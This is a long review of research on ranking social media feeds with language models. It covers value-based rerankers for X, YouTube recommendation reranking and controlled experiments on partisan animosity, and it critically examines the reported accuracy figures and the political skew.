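Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026, as the final day of service and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a lesson for fields that rely on such services for measurement. From January 2027, nobody outside Google will be able to rerun these two rankers exactly. Researchers could train a substitute, since some of the rated comments are public, but its scores would differ. OpenAI can also withdraw the models behind the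 other systems. The prompts and definitions would still be usable with a new model, but it might answer differently.

### Predicting approval from both parties

Diverse Approval, another of Stray and colleagues' rankers, scores a post by who is predicted to like it rather than by particular qualities in the post. GPT-4o-mini estimates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would each find the post. A post qualifies if both estimates are at least 3, and its score is the lower of the two.

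Using the lower number prevents enthusiasm on one side from making up for dislike on the other. A post with estimates of 5 and 2 fails, while one with 3 and 3 qualifies despite its lower average. The designers reason that people who write posts that appeal to both sides have probably considered how the other side will react. Community Notes, X's system for adding context to posts, uses a similar principle, but real people rate the notes. Diverse Approval relies only on a model's guesses about two imaginary average voters, and the team did not systematically check those guesses.

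This ranker also replaces posts. Every few hours, the server collected new material from a fixed list of sources, including news outlets, civil society groups, governors and members of Congress, and the model scored it in advance. When a participant opened a feed, a smaller model found the posts about political or social issues, and the server replaced them with approved ones. If such posts made up less than 15% of the feed, the server added more. It could therefore replace a friend's complaint about a school closure with a senator's announcement. Any effect on the reader might come from losing the friend's post, from gaining the senator's, or from the senator's appeal to both parties.

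### The engagement filter that comes first

Systems that only reorder posts can't restore those the engagement filter has removed, and the loss can be large. X starts with well over a thousand candidates, and Alexandria sees about 70 of the posts left after X's filtering. Suppose there are 1,500 candidates and 75 of them, or 5%, are thoughtful posts about politics. If X picked at random, three or four of these would reach Alexandria. If X's ranking let them through at a fifth of that rate, a typical batch would contain one at most. Alexandria could move that post to the top, but the rest of the feed would be other kinds of posts. A platform that ranked all 1,500 candidates for the same quality could fill the first 75 places with thoughtful political posts.

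When an extension moves hostile posts down, the posts that take their places have also passed the engagement filter. Reordering makes less difference to people who read a lot. Stray and colleagues' extension reranked only the first batch of posts, which on X was 50. With the two Perspective rankers, a participant who read the whole batch saw the same posts as without the extension, but in a different order. Later posts appeared in X's usual order.

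One advantage of the filter is that it keeps the feed interesting. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found no need to include engagement in their formula because X had already selected every post partly for predicted engagement. A platform that sorted its full inventory by honesty alone might show people sincere posts from strangers about subjects they don't care about. It would have to decide how much weight to give predicted interest relative to honesty, and experiments with extensions provide little evidence about the right balance.

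Researchers can enlarge the pool of posts, but the methods have drawbacks. For one test outside the live feed, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gathered about 270 posts per person and showed the top 20, but collecting that many would take too long each time someone opened X. In the part of the ten-day experiment that increased hostile content, Piccardi and colleagues used posts from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning. Those posts had also passed an engagement filter, but one tuned to a different person. Diverse Approval avoids the platform's filter by collecting posts directly from its list of sources, so its designers, instead of X, decide whose posts are eligible.

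## How accurate and even-handed the models' judgements are

A feed sorted by compassion or hostility can only be as good as the model's ratings of the posts. Researchers have mostly checked those ratings against human readers', and models agree with the average reader about as closely as another single reader does. This is good evidence that models accurately rate qualities that show in the text, such as compassion, but weak evidence that they accurately rate honesty, because readers often can't tell from a post whether its author is truthful. When researchers let models pick or order the items themselves, the results changed a lot with the instructions and the choice of model. In one set of posts from X, the models' picks leaned left.

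### How closely models match human readers

Kolluri and colleagues tested 12 of the 78 values in Alexandria's library, two from each of its six source lists. For each value, they took about 30 posts from real feeds. GPT-4o-mini had rated roughly a third of these as not reflecting the value, a third as reflecting it weakly and a third strongly. Five people then rated each post on the same scale from 0 to 2, and the team averaged the five ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number.

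For 81.2% of posts, the model and the people agreed on whether a value was present at all. Agreement ranged from 68.8% for "Restraint" to 100% for "Biological and Physiological needs". A post about food or sleep is easier to recognise than one about controlling desires through strict social norms, which may explain the difference.

The team also measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between two sets of ratings. If people settle on 1 and the model gives a 2, the error for that post is 1. The model's average error was 0.45, compared with 0.61 for a single person's rating measured against the average of the other four. The model had a lower error than a single person on 10 of the 12 values.

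A model can beat individual people on this measure just by giving middling answers. Suppose five people rate a post 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2. The average is 1, so a model that answers 1 has no error, while the people's ratings are on average one point away from the mean of the other four. The model gets this perfect score even though the people disagree outright about whether the post reflects the value.

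The posts were also easier to judge than those in a live feed, because the team had used a language model to filter out posts that a stranger couldn't follow without more context. Alexandria has to score such posts. The sample also contained many examples of values that are rare on X, so accuracy in a real feed could be higher or lower than 81.2%.

It is hard to tell whether the model flagged too many posts or too few, because the published columns for precision and recall may be swapped. Precision is the share of the posts the model flagged that people also flagged, and recall is the share of the posts people flagged that the model also flagged. Given how the team chose the posts, the model should have flagged about two-thirds of them for every value, and the results fit that only if the columns are swapped. As printed, the figures for "Spam, Reposts, Bots" imply that the model flagged 30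 of 31 posts and people flagged 22. If the columns are swapped, the model flagged 22 and people flagged 30. A user who turns spam down would see harmless posts pushed down the feed in the first case and spam left up in the second.

In a much larger test of the 19 Schwartz values, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings of 4,562 posts (4,503 according to the appendix). Epstein and colleagues had collected the posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's mean absolute error was 0.95, against 1.07 for a single person. These errors can't be compared directly with Alexandria's, because the scale here runs from 0 to 6.

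The model was further from the consensus than a single person was on stimulation, achievement and personal security. (The main text has hedonism instead of personal security, but in the results table the model is closer to the consensus on hedonism than a single person is.) Caring was among the hardest values to judge for both, with an error of 1.31 for the model and 1.62 for a single person. Errors were much smaller for dominance and wealth, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model is better at recognising them, because most posts don't express most values, and a program that always answered 0 would have a small error on any value that rarely comes up.

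### Rare features and misleading accuracy

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4's ratings of hostile and antidemocratic content. GPT-4 rated political posts from 1 to 3 on each of the eight features that the later ten-day experiment on X also used. The researchers compared its ratings with their own on 200 posts they had not used when writing its instructions.

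The overall scores, which run from 8 to 24, put the posts in a similar order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75. Krippendorff's alpha for these scores was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Agreement on individual features was much less even:

| Feature | Posts with the same rating | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the other party's supporters | 90.5% | 0.81 |
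| Support for partisan violence | 90.0% | 0.73 |
| Skepticism toward facts that favor the other side | 56.0% | 0.51 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 97.5% | 0.32 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 72.5% | −0.09 |

Support for undemocratic candidates has the highest accuracy in the table but one of the lowest alphas. The team gave 99% of the posts the lowest rating, 1, for this feature, so a program that always answered 1 would have been more accurate than GPT-4.

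For undemocratic practices, agreement was slightly worse than chance, and the rating instructions may be part of the reason. A post gets a 2 if it contains partisan name-calling or exaggeration, even if it doesn't support any undemocratic practice. It gets a 3 only if it supports such a practice and contains both name-calling and exaggeration. So a calm argument for closing polling stations in the other party's strongholds doesn't fit any of the three ratings.

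Jia and colleagues note that these two features barely affected the overall ranking, because nearly every post had the lowest rating on them. That is reassuring if the aim is to make feeds generally less hostile, but much less so if it is to catch the rare post that endorses something undemocratic. The ten-day experiment used GPT-3.5 with yes-or-no questions, so these figures don't apply directly to it.

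### Why honesty is harder to score

All three tests treat the typical human rating as the right answer. That is reasonable for many qualities, because whether a post comes across as caring, for example, depends largely on how readers take it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that values have no objectively correct labels. Honesty is different because it depends on whether the author believes what the post says, and readers can all be wrong about that.

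Alexandria has separate values for honesty and accuracy. It defines "Honest" as being sincere and truthful, and "Accuracy (factuality)" as ensuring that information is correct and reliable. A person who passes on a false rumour in good faith is honest but inaccurate, and a company that quotes a true statistic to mislead is dishonest, though accurate in a narrow sense.

Suppose two people post, "I lost my job today and I don't know how to tell my kids." One means it, and the other copied it to collect likes. The posts are identical, so a model given only the text has no basis for scoring them differently. More raters wouldn't help, because they would read the same words. If all five raters believed both posts, a model that rated both as strongly honest would get a perfect score.

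A model can recognise that a post praises honesty, admits something embarrassing or owns up to a mistake. Turning up "Honest" is therefore likely to promote posts that seem candid, which a practised liar can also write. If a large platform rewarded such posts, people would have a reason to write more of them, true or not.

Factual accuracy is easier to check in principle, since the model may recognise a well-known falsehood from its training. But its training can't help it verify a claim about a recent event, such as a bridge closing this morning. Under Alexandria's instructions, the model should give unclear cases a 0, but it should also make its best guess when it doesn't know. A 2 for accuracy could therefore mean that the model recognised a true claim or only that the post sounded authoritative.

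Kolluri and colleagues did not include "Honest" or "Accuracy (factuality)" among the 12 values they compared with human ratings. The nearest ones they tested were "Knowledgeable People" and "Knowledge, informativeness", both with 73.3% agreement, but a post can sound knowledgeable and still be wrong. The gap matters because users wanted both untested values. In the team's experiment with 257 people, both were among the 14 values that participants reliably increased the weight of, whether they had the full library or only one of its source lists.

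The team also gave three other language models pairs of feeds, one ranked by a participant's chosen values and one in X's order, and asked which was which. The models were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is decent evidence that the reranking changes a feed in a recognisable way. It is little evidence that the models judge honesty correctly, because models trained on similar text may all mistake a confessional tone for truthfulness.

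A direct test would need posts whose truth researchers could establish independently. For honesty, they could compare the model's ratings of stories whose writers later admitted inventing them with its ratings of similar, confirmed stories. For accuracy, they could use claims that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. A platform could also use an author's record of corrections and false claims, although new users have no record, and even reliable people sometimes lie.

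### Asking a model to rank everything at once

A system can give a model the whole list of posts and ask for a new order, instead of rating each post and applying a formula. The value judgements are then contained in the wording of the request. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this on YouTube's sidebar recommendations in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*.

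The team started with the viewing histories of people in the United States between 2021 and 2022. Automated accounts had replayed these histories and recorded the 30 videos YouTube suggested after each video. The team split the data into 9,848 overlapping sessions from 97 people and kept only sessions with substantial political or social content. Each session contained ten watched videos and the suggestions that followed. GPT-4o-mini, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight model Qwen3.8 each reranked the suggestions using short summaries of the videos.

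One prompt contained only an instruction to match the ranking to the person's recent viewing. The other added a social constraint, which was to broaden the range of topics and political views while keeping the list relevant, and to move conspiratorial or extreme political videos down.

The main results cover the 5,965 sessions with right-leaning histories, because there were too few left-leaning ones for stable estimates. Each number in the table is the probability that a video of the given kind ranks above a randomly chosen video of any other kind, so 0.5 is no better than a random order. Ranges cover the three models.

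| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Personalization only | With the social constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest in content to what the person watched next | 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| On the main topics of recent viewing | 0.51 | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Same political lean as recent viewing | 0.50 | 0.59 to 0.71 | 0.13 to 0.24 lower than with personalization only |
| Conspiratorial or extreme | 0.48 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.24 to 0.43 |

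When the prompt asked only for personalization, all three models moved relevant videos up. They also moved up videos that matched the person's politics, although the prompt didn't mention politics. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos as well. The share of such videos in the top five places, with higher places counting for more, rose from 20% in YouTube's order to 35%.

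GPT-5.6 Sol showed no significant increase. In a separate test, it refused 590 of 600 requests to favor partisan videos, so built-in safeguards may also have prevented an increase here, though Ghasemian and colleagues couldn't confirm this.

Methods other than language models can have the same problem. The team tried a simpler method that ranks videos by how similar their text is to the person's history, and it promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos even more strongly, at 0.68. If someone's history contains conspiracy videos, a system that only matches it will tend to find more of them.

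The team then built artificial sessions to test whether the models ranked videos by topic or by political lean. When every candidate covered the same topic as the person's history, all three models favored videos with the same lean as that history. When topic and lean conflicted, the models prioritized topic for abortion and immigration. For example, if a person's history contained strongly right-wing videos about abortion, the models ranked left-wing videos about abortion above right-wing videos about other subjects. For elections, where the topic is less distinct, they mostly ranked by lean.

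With all three models, the social constraint pushed conspiratorial and extreme videos lower than YouTube had ranked them. It also removed most of the gain in relevance, though the constrained lists were still at least as relevant as YouTube's by these measures. Ghasemian and colleagues take this as a sign that a safer ranking can remain usable.

That comparison unfairly favors the constrained lists, because YouTube doesn't aim to rank videos by how closely they resemble earlier ones. In the 1.1% of sessions where the video the person watched next was on the list, YouTube ranked it well above chance. Nobody watched the reranked suggestions, so the study can't show whether people would like them as much as YouTube's. The constraint was also meant to widen the range of political views near the top, but the range was no wider than in YouTube's order.

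### What counts as "problematic"

The findings about conspiratorial and extreme videos depend on a label that people apply inconsistently. Two research assistants labelled 300 videos as "problematic" or not, and a third person settled their disagreements. The team reports the initial agreement as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree on half of the videos by chance and actually agree on 72%, kappa is 0.22 ÷ 0.5, or 0.44. The assistants also reached a kappa of 0.44. This is well above chance, but it leaves many videos that one careful person would call problematic and another wouldn't.

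GPT-4o-mini then labelled the full collection. Against the settled human labels, it found 88% of the problematic videos (recall), but only 62% of the videos it flagged were problematic (precision). The constrained rankings therefore probably pushed down some ordinary political commentary.

Random labelling mistakes usually make a difference look smaller, so they are unlikely to explain the large drops in the table. Mistakes shared by the ranker and the labeller would be more worrying, because they would make the ranking look better than it was. GPT-4o-mini did both the ranking and the labelling in one of the three comparisons, but the drops were larger for the other two models, which is somewhat reassuring.

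Two other models did the same labelling task. The last column shows how many videos each model would flag, at these rates, in a collection with 100 problematic videos.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Kappa with human labels | Videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 88% | 0.41 | 142 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% | 57% | 0.42 | 78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 69% | 0.44 | 103 |

As measured by kappa, all three models agree with the human labels about as well as the two assistants agreed with each other. But a platform that used GPT-4o-mini would move down nearly twice as many videos as one that used Claude Sonnet 5. Kappa isn't enough to choose between them, because the choice depends on whether it is worse to miss an extreme video or to demote a harmless one.

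### How the wording of a request changes the feed

Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, tested wording more systematically. They collected 5,000 posts each from X, Bluesky and Reddit, then repeatedly gave a model 100 random posts from one platform and asked it to pick ten. They tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with six requests, including ones for popular, engaging or informative posts. The models saw up to 200 characters of each post and nothing about its author, its likes or the person reading. The researchers ran each of the 54 combinations of platform, model and request 100 times, so the models saw 540,000 posts, counting repeats, and picked 54,000.

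The wording of the request had a large effect on the toxicity of the posts the models picked, which the team measured from 0 to 1 with a separate classifier. When asked for posts that would get likes, shares and comments, Claude picked posts that scored 0.138 higher than the ones it had to choose from, which roughly doubled the average. When asked for informative posts, it picked ones that scored 0.103 lower. Gemini's picks changed almost as much, and GPT-4o Mini's much less. A model that is well behaved as a chatbot could therefore still pick more toxic posts when asked for engagement.

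The paper's main finding is that all three models favored polarizing posts. The average polarization score, also from 0 to 1, was 0.231 higher among the posts they picked when they were asked for posts that would provoke thought or debate, and 0.149 higher when they were asked for informative ones. With the instruction "Rank these posts" and no stated goal, the difference was 0.208. Pagan and colleagues conclude that a prompt without a goal is not a neutral baseline, because the model then applies its own preferences.

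That conclusion holds up, but "polarizing" may be the wrong word for what the models preferred. The same model scored posts for polarization and sorted them by topic, and the average scores closely track the share of posts about news and social concerns. The average was 0.45 on X, where 44.6% of posts were on that topic, 0.80 on Bluesky (77.5%), and 0.82 on Reddit (82.3%). The score may therefore largely measure whether a post is about the news. The models did favor news heavily. With no stated goal, the share of X posts about news rose by 35 percentage points and the share about daily life fell by 24. This is a real change to the feed, but it doesn't necessarily make the feed more divisive.

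Settings in the systems that score posts for values could matter in a similar way. One is temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Kolluri and colleagues set it to 0, which makes answers as repeatable as possible, while Jahanbakhsh and colleagues set it to 1, so the same post could get a different score on a second try. Alexandria puts all of a user's active values in one request, so turning on a new value might also change the model's ratings for the others.

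### Political skew

Pagan and colleagues also examined which authors' posts the models picked from X. They used two small language models to estimate each author's political leaning from their profile and posts, and recorded a leaning only when the two estimates matched. Left-leaning authors wrote 17.9% of the available posts, and their share of the picked posts was 9 percentage points higher on average. Right-leaning authors wrote 43.4% of the available posts, and their share of the picked posts was 4.2 points lower.

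By these averages, right-leaning authors still wrote more of the picks (about 39%) than left-leaning authors (about 27%), so the team overstates the change when it says this inverts the dataset's political make-up.

The skew also depended on the request. Left-leaning authors gained 16.7 points when the models were asked for posts that would provoke debate, 14.4 when there was no stated goal, and nothing when the request was for popular posts. Right-leaning authors were slightly overrepresented when the request was for engaging posts.

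The models couldn't see who had written a post, so any preference must have come from the text. Left-leaning authors in this dataset may simply have posted more about the news, which the models favored anyway. The team's analysis supports this explanation, because topic and polarization score helped predict which posts the models picked, while the author's politics added almost nothing. The data also covered only 279 authors, so a few prolific ones could have had a large influence. The results show that this kind of ranking can favor one side, but not that the models would prefer a left-wing post to an equally good right-wing one.

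They also don't show whether models are fair when they label posts for honesty, compassion or hostility. The accuracy tests of value labels don't settle this, because they break down results by value or feature, not by political side. Suppose a model labels 100 harmless posts from each party and wrongly calls 20 of the 200 hostile. Its accuracy is 90% whether the mistakes are split evenly or all fall on one party, but in the second case a fifth of that party's harmless posts would move down the feed.

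A good way to test whether a model scores the parties differently would be to swap the names of the parties and politicians in a post and check whether its score changes. Comparing how often each party's posts move down is a weaker test, because one side may have posted more hostile content. The swap would be especially useful for Diverse Approval, which relies on a model's unchecked guesses about what each party's voters would like. If the guesses were wrong for one party, the feed would favor posts that suit the other party while its designers believed that both sides approved.

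## Controlled tests on prepared and copied feeds

Even if a model scores posts accurately, reordering a feed may not affect the people who read it. Researchers have tested this in short, controlled sessions in which participants read prepared feeds, read copies of their own feeds, or used a new tool on X for a few minutes. People who read a feed with hostile posts at the bottom felt less cold toward the other party than people who read an engagement-ranked feed, but a chronological feed had about the same effect. People who chose the values themselves could usually tell which version of their feed followed their choice, though less reliably when they had combined several values.

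### Sixty political posts

Jia and colleagues ran their studies in 2023, before the live experiments. The ten-day experiment on X later had the same goal. Jia and colleagues built a mock social network called PolitiFeed and filled it with public Facebook posts about politics. Two researchers rated 405 posts by hand on the eight hostile and antidemocratic features, to test whether the idea worked with careful human ratings before using a language model to rate posts.

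In the first experiment, 1,380 Democrats and Republicans each saw one of six feeds, chosen at random, or no feed. Those with a feed read 60 posts, which took about seven minutes on average. Everyone then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer. The team reversed the scale, so that 100 is the coldest rating, and called the result partisan animosity.

The table shows the average for each group and its difference from the engagement group. The differences are adjusted for participants' party, so subtracting the averages doesn't give exactly the same numbers. The confidence intervals were calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

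| What participants saw | Average animosity | Difference from engagement feed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feed | 70.1 | −8.1 | −12.2 to −4.0 |
| Hostile posts at the bottom | 73.3 | −5.0 | −9.1 to −0.8 |
| Newest posts first | 73.6 | −4.8 | −8.9 to −0.7 |
| Hostile posts replaced with others | 74.4 | −4.5 | −8.6 to −0.3 |
| Hostile posts blurred behind a warning | 75.0 | −3.2 | −7.1 to 0.7 |
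| Equal treatment of left and right | 77.5 | −1.0 | −5.0 to 3.1 |
| Most likes, comments and shares first | 78.7 | – | – |

Moving hostile posts to the bottom of the feed lowered animosity by about 5 degrees (0.25 standard deviations) compared with engagement ranking. A drop of that size would move someone from the middle of the engagement-ranking group to about its 40th percentile. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

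The chronological feed did just as well without requiring anyone to rate posts. The difference between it and the feed with hostile posts at the bottom was 0.2 degrees, with a confidence interval of roughly −4.7 to 4.4, so either could be somewhat better. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that engagement ranking may be the main danger. They argue that platforms prefer to curate their feeds, and that the new ranking gives them a less harmful way to do it.

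People who saw no feed had the lowest animosity. Nobody rated the parties before reading, so the experiment can't show that any feed made people warmer than before. It seems more likely that seven minutes of popular political posts made people colder, and that the better feeds reduced this effect.

The evidence from this first experiment is also weaker than it looks. Jia and colleagues say they used a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence the more comparisons a study makes, but the published significance levels for these comparisons match uncorrected ones. With a correction for all 21 pairs of groups, the only significant differences would be that the no-feed group had less animosity than the engagement group and the balanced-feed group. The main result would be hard to trust from this experiment alone, but the team repeated it.

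### The same test with GPT-4's ratings

The repeat, in June 2023, had 558 new participants and compared three feeds. One ranked posts by engagement. The other two put hostile posts last, one using the researchers' ratings and the other using GPT-4's. GPT-4's overall scores agreed fairly well with the researchers', but its ratings of some features did not. Average animosity was 74.8 with the engagement feed, 69.0 with the researchers' ratings and 69.3 with GPT-4's. Both differences from the engagement feed were significant after correction and about as large as in the first experiment.

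This is decent evidence that the effect is real and that a language model can stand in for the human raters. But the team left out the chronological feed this time, so the repeat doesn't help settle whether the ratings add anything to newest-first order.

The first experiment also measured support for undemocratic practices, and no feed had a detectable effect on it. The team calls its method a "democratic attitude" feed, which may be misleading because the feed made people less cold toward opponents but wasn't shown to make them more committed to democracy.

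In both experiments the effect seemed larger among people weakly attached to their party. The team had not planned this analysis, and in some comparisons the gap was small. In the first experiment, for example, the feed that put hostile posts last had an effect of 0.29 standard deviations among weak partisans and 0.22 among strong ones.

Ordinary feeds also contain far less politics. Jia and colleagues cite estimates that about 6% of posts on Twitter and 2% on Facebook are political. At those rates, a user would have to scroll through 1,000 tweets or 3,000 Facebook posts to see the 60 political posts that participants read in one sitting. A large Facebook experiment during the 2020 US election switched people to a chronological feed and found little change in affective polarization. The team offers the difference in political content as one reason why its own study did find an effect. Another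 is that a thermometer reading taken right after someone views a feed may capture a passing reaction, while the Facebook researchers were looking for a change in a long-held attitude.

### Satisfaction, time and free speech

Participants also rated their satisfaction with the feeds from 1 to 7. The average was 4.5 for the engagement feed, 4.8 for the one that put hostile posts last, and 5.2 for the one that replaced them. Democrats were more satisfied with both altered feeds than with the engagement feed, while Republicans preferred only the one that replaced hostile posts.

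Jia and colleagues also conclude that the new ranking did not reduce engagement, because participants spent no less time on it. In the first experiment, they averaged 489 seconds with hostile posts ranked last and 400 with the engagement feed, but times varied so much that the true difference could be anywhere from about a minute less to four minutes more with the new ranking. In the repeat, all three groups averaged between 310 and 326 seconds. However, participants were paid to read 60 posts, so the time they took is very weak evidence of whether they would have opened the app again the next day, which is the kind of engagement platforms care about.

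Participants who saw blurred posts felt more strongly that the platform threatened free expression, by 0.57 to 0.77 standard deviations compared with the other feeds. Replacing posts is a more drastic step, but it caused no such concern, probably because participants could not see that anything was missing. A real platform could not count on keeping the replacements secret, and if users or journalists found out, people might object as much as participants did to the blurring, or more.

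The team also reports that the warnings backfired with conservatives, though this could easily be chance. Republicans who saw the blurred posts had slightly higher animosity than those who saw the engagement feed (74.7 versus 72.4), but the feeds' effects did not differ significantly between the parties.

### Picking out a feed ranked by one value

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by a value they cared about. If they can't, sliders for choosing values may be of little use.

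In the team's first study, in March 2025, 141 X users in the United States filled in a 57-question survey that ranked the 19 Schwartz values by their importance to each person. A browser extension copied posts from each person's For You feed. The researchers showed each participant two unlabelled feeds side by side, each with 20 posts from the same pool of about 270. One feed had the posts that X ranked highest, and the other had the posts that scored highest on a single value. Participants read a definition of the value and picked the feed that contained more of it. They did this once for each of four values near the top of their own list.

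Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials. Since guessing would be right half the time, this rate would result if they recognised the feed in about 52% of trials and guessed in the rest. About 37% of participants got all four right, compared with the 6% expected from guessing alone.

The results varied widely by value, but many of the figures rest on very few trials:

| Value | Trials | Correct |
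|---|---|---|
| Dominance (power) | 4 | 100% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% |
| Universal concern (equality) | 55 | 89.1% |
| Societal security | 45 | 75.6% |
| Independent thought | 84 | 72.6% |
| Independent action | 71 | 62.0% |
| Interpersonal conformity (respect) | 17 | 47.1% |

The perfect score for dominance is weak evidence, because someone guessing would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting four out of four. The figures for caring and universal concern are more reliable. The paper's text reports the 100% for preservation of nature, but its table lists preservation of nature at 90%.

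Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that some values are harder to explain than others, and that X's ranking may already favor novelty and independence, which would leave less contrast between the two feeds. The second explanation fits their later finding that pleasure and novelty were the values most strongly present in the ordinary feeds they examined. Respect may have scored low because it is defined as "avoiding upsetting or harming other people," and it's hard to see someone avoiding something in a post.

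The test conditions made recognition easier. An extension running live on X has far fewer than 270 posts to choose from. Participants also knew which value to look for and cared about it.

### Combining several values

In July 2025 the team gave 250 other people the sliders. Everyone saw all 19, but the researchers randomly limited how many each person could move to between one and five, or let them move all of them. Participants adjusted their feed and watched it change, then tried to pick it out from X's version in four trials, each with new posts.

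People who moved one slider identified the feed correctly 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people who moved more than one. After allowing for guessing, this means they recognised the feed in about 45% of trials with one slider and about 23% with several. Accuracy did not fall steadily beyond two sliders, and five values were not clearly worse than two. The team's planned test for a steady decline found no significant effect (p = 0.14). The team compared one slider with several only after seeing the data, but an earlier pilot with 150 people had shown the same sudden drop, so chance is a less likely explanation.

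Participants might also have been picking whichever feed looked less like ordinary X, without noticing any values. To check, the researchers asked 69 more people to compare their value-ranked feed with a random selection of the same posts. They correctly identified the value-ranked feed 71.1% of the time with one slider and 69.4% with all 19. Since neither feed was in X's order, they must have noticed something about the posts.

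The sliders also give some evidence on whether people want to read about the values they hold. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between a person's settings and their survey answers was 0.39. People tended to turn up the values they cared about, with many exceptions. The team watched another 13 people use the sliders while thinking aloud. One cared about nature but turned it down, expecting X to amplify the worst of any discussion about it. Another turned up achievement to get posts about AI, and was pleased that it also brought up a favorite motivational speaker.

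Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also conclude that people respected the conflicts in Schwartz's circle, giving similar weights to neighbouring values and different weights to opposite ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the average correlation is only −0.15. With the formula as printed, a negative correlation would also mean that people did the reverse, so it appears that either the formula has the wrong sign or the conclusion is reversed.

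### How different the new order was

The team compared the order of posts in the value-ranked and engagement feeds using Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of posts and checks whether both feeds put the same one first:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose one feed shows four posts in the order A, B, C, D and another shows them in the order B, A, D, C. Of the six pairs of posts, four are in the same order in both feeds and two (A and B, C and D) are reversed, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Like the Spearman correlation, tau ranges from −1 to 1.

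For 188 feeds made by the 47 people with all the sliders, the average was 0.06, so the two feeds agreed on about 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected from unrelated orders. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67, so a few people got an order close to X's and a few got one closer to its reverse.

This shows that the sliders substantially changed the order of the feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also take it as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. But a tau near zero means that the two orders are unrelated rather than opposed, and sorting the posts by length might give a similar result. The comparison also covers only posts that X had already selected. X could have picked posts that suit a person's values quite well and then ordered them by something else.

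A feed can also be recognisable and very different from X's without being better. Someone who asked for more humility might correctly identify the feed reranked for it and still find it dull. Participants were asked to identify a feed, not to say which they would rather read, and each took part in only one session. The team acknowledges that only a longer study could show whether people would choose such a feed over X's, or how it would affect them.

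### What people did with 78 values

Kolluri and colleagues tested whether people benefit from a large choice of values. They interviewed 12 people who tried Alexandria on their own X feeds, first with one of the six published lists of values and then with the full library. Ten preferred the full library. Several said it let them be more precise or offered wording that made more sense to them. One came across "Obedient", thought of videos celebrating traditional wives, and realised they wanted to avoid this. But everyone tried the short list first, so practice or the pleasure of being given more values may explain some of the preference.

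In the larger experiment, 257 people adjusted their feeds for ten minutes. Of these, 44 had the full library, and the other 213 each had one of the six lists. The table gives the average weight for some of the values that people in both groups reliably turned up or down.

| Value | Full library | Single list |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Quality of Content | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Wisdom | 0.33 | 0.68 |
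| Care, compassion, empathy | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Honest | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy (factuality) | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Restraint | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Spam, Reposts, Bots | −0.33 | −0.70 |

The average of 0.28 for "Honest" may not be what the typical person chose, since the average would be the same if 28 people in 100 turned it all the way up and the rest left it alone. With only 44 people, the margin of error is about 0.19 either way, so the results don't show that people want cheerfulness more than honesty.

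Most weights were closer to zero with the full library. The weight for "Equality" fell from 0.50 to 0.07, and Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people replaced it with more specific values, such as "Tolerance" or "Broadminded". But people with ten minutes and 78 sliders may also have overlooked some or run out of patience. The people with short lists provide better evidence for a large library. Of these, 84 named a value their list lacked, and the full library had a match for about two-thirds of those values. It had no match for others, such as "queerness" or building great wealth.

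The tool's design also influenced what people chose. Everyone with the full library first saw the same five values, and the extension then recommended ten more based on their answers. "Knowledge, informativeness" was among the first five, and 72% of people turned it up, more than any other value. "Collectivism" was also among the first five, and it tied with spam as the value people most often turned down. People might have made these choices anyway, but a different first five could well have produced a different list of what users want.

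These findings are in some tension with the slider studies. People liked having a large library, and those with the full one had about 38 values active on average, yet Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that recognition dropped as soon as people combined more than one. With that many active, a single value such as honesty may have had very little influence on the order. People can feel in control of a feed without being able to tell what the controls did.

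### Describing a feed in ordinary language

Instead of using a list of values, some researchers let people describe what they want in their own words, but people leave things out. Someone who asks for sports news may forget to mention that they can't stand soccer. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an interview with a language model could fill in such gaps.

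Four hundred people in the United States took part, and each began by describing a feed in their own words. Half then answered a model's questions about the purpose of the feed, its topics, and the tone and quality of posts they wanted. The other half wrote a second description with a written reminder to consider the same things. GPT-5 used each description to filter and rank posts from a fixed set of up to 20,000 from Bluesky, a network that lets users build their own feeds. Participants then rated the top 20 posts from both of their feeds, which appeared in random order, and said which feed they preferred.

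| | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the feed from their first description |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| After a written reminder | 33% | 37% | 28% |

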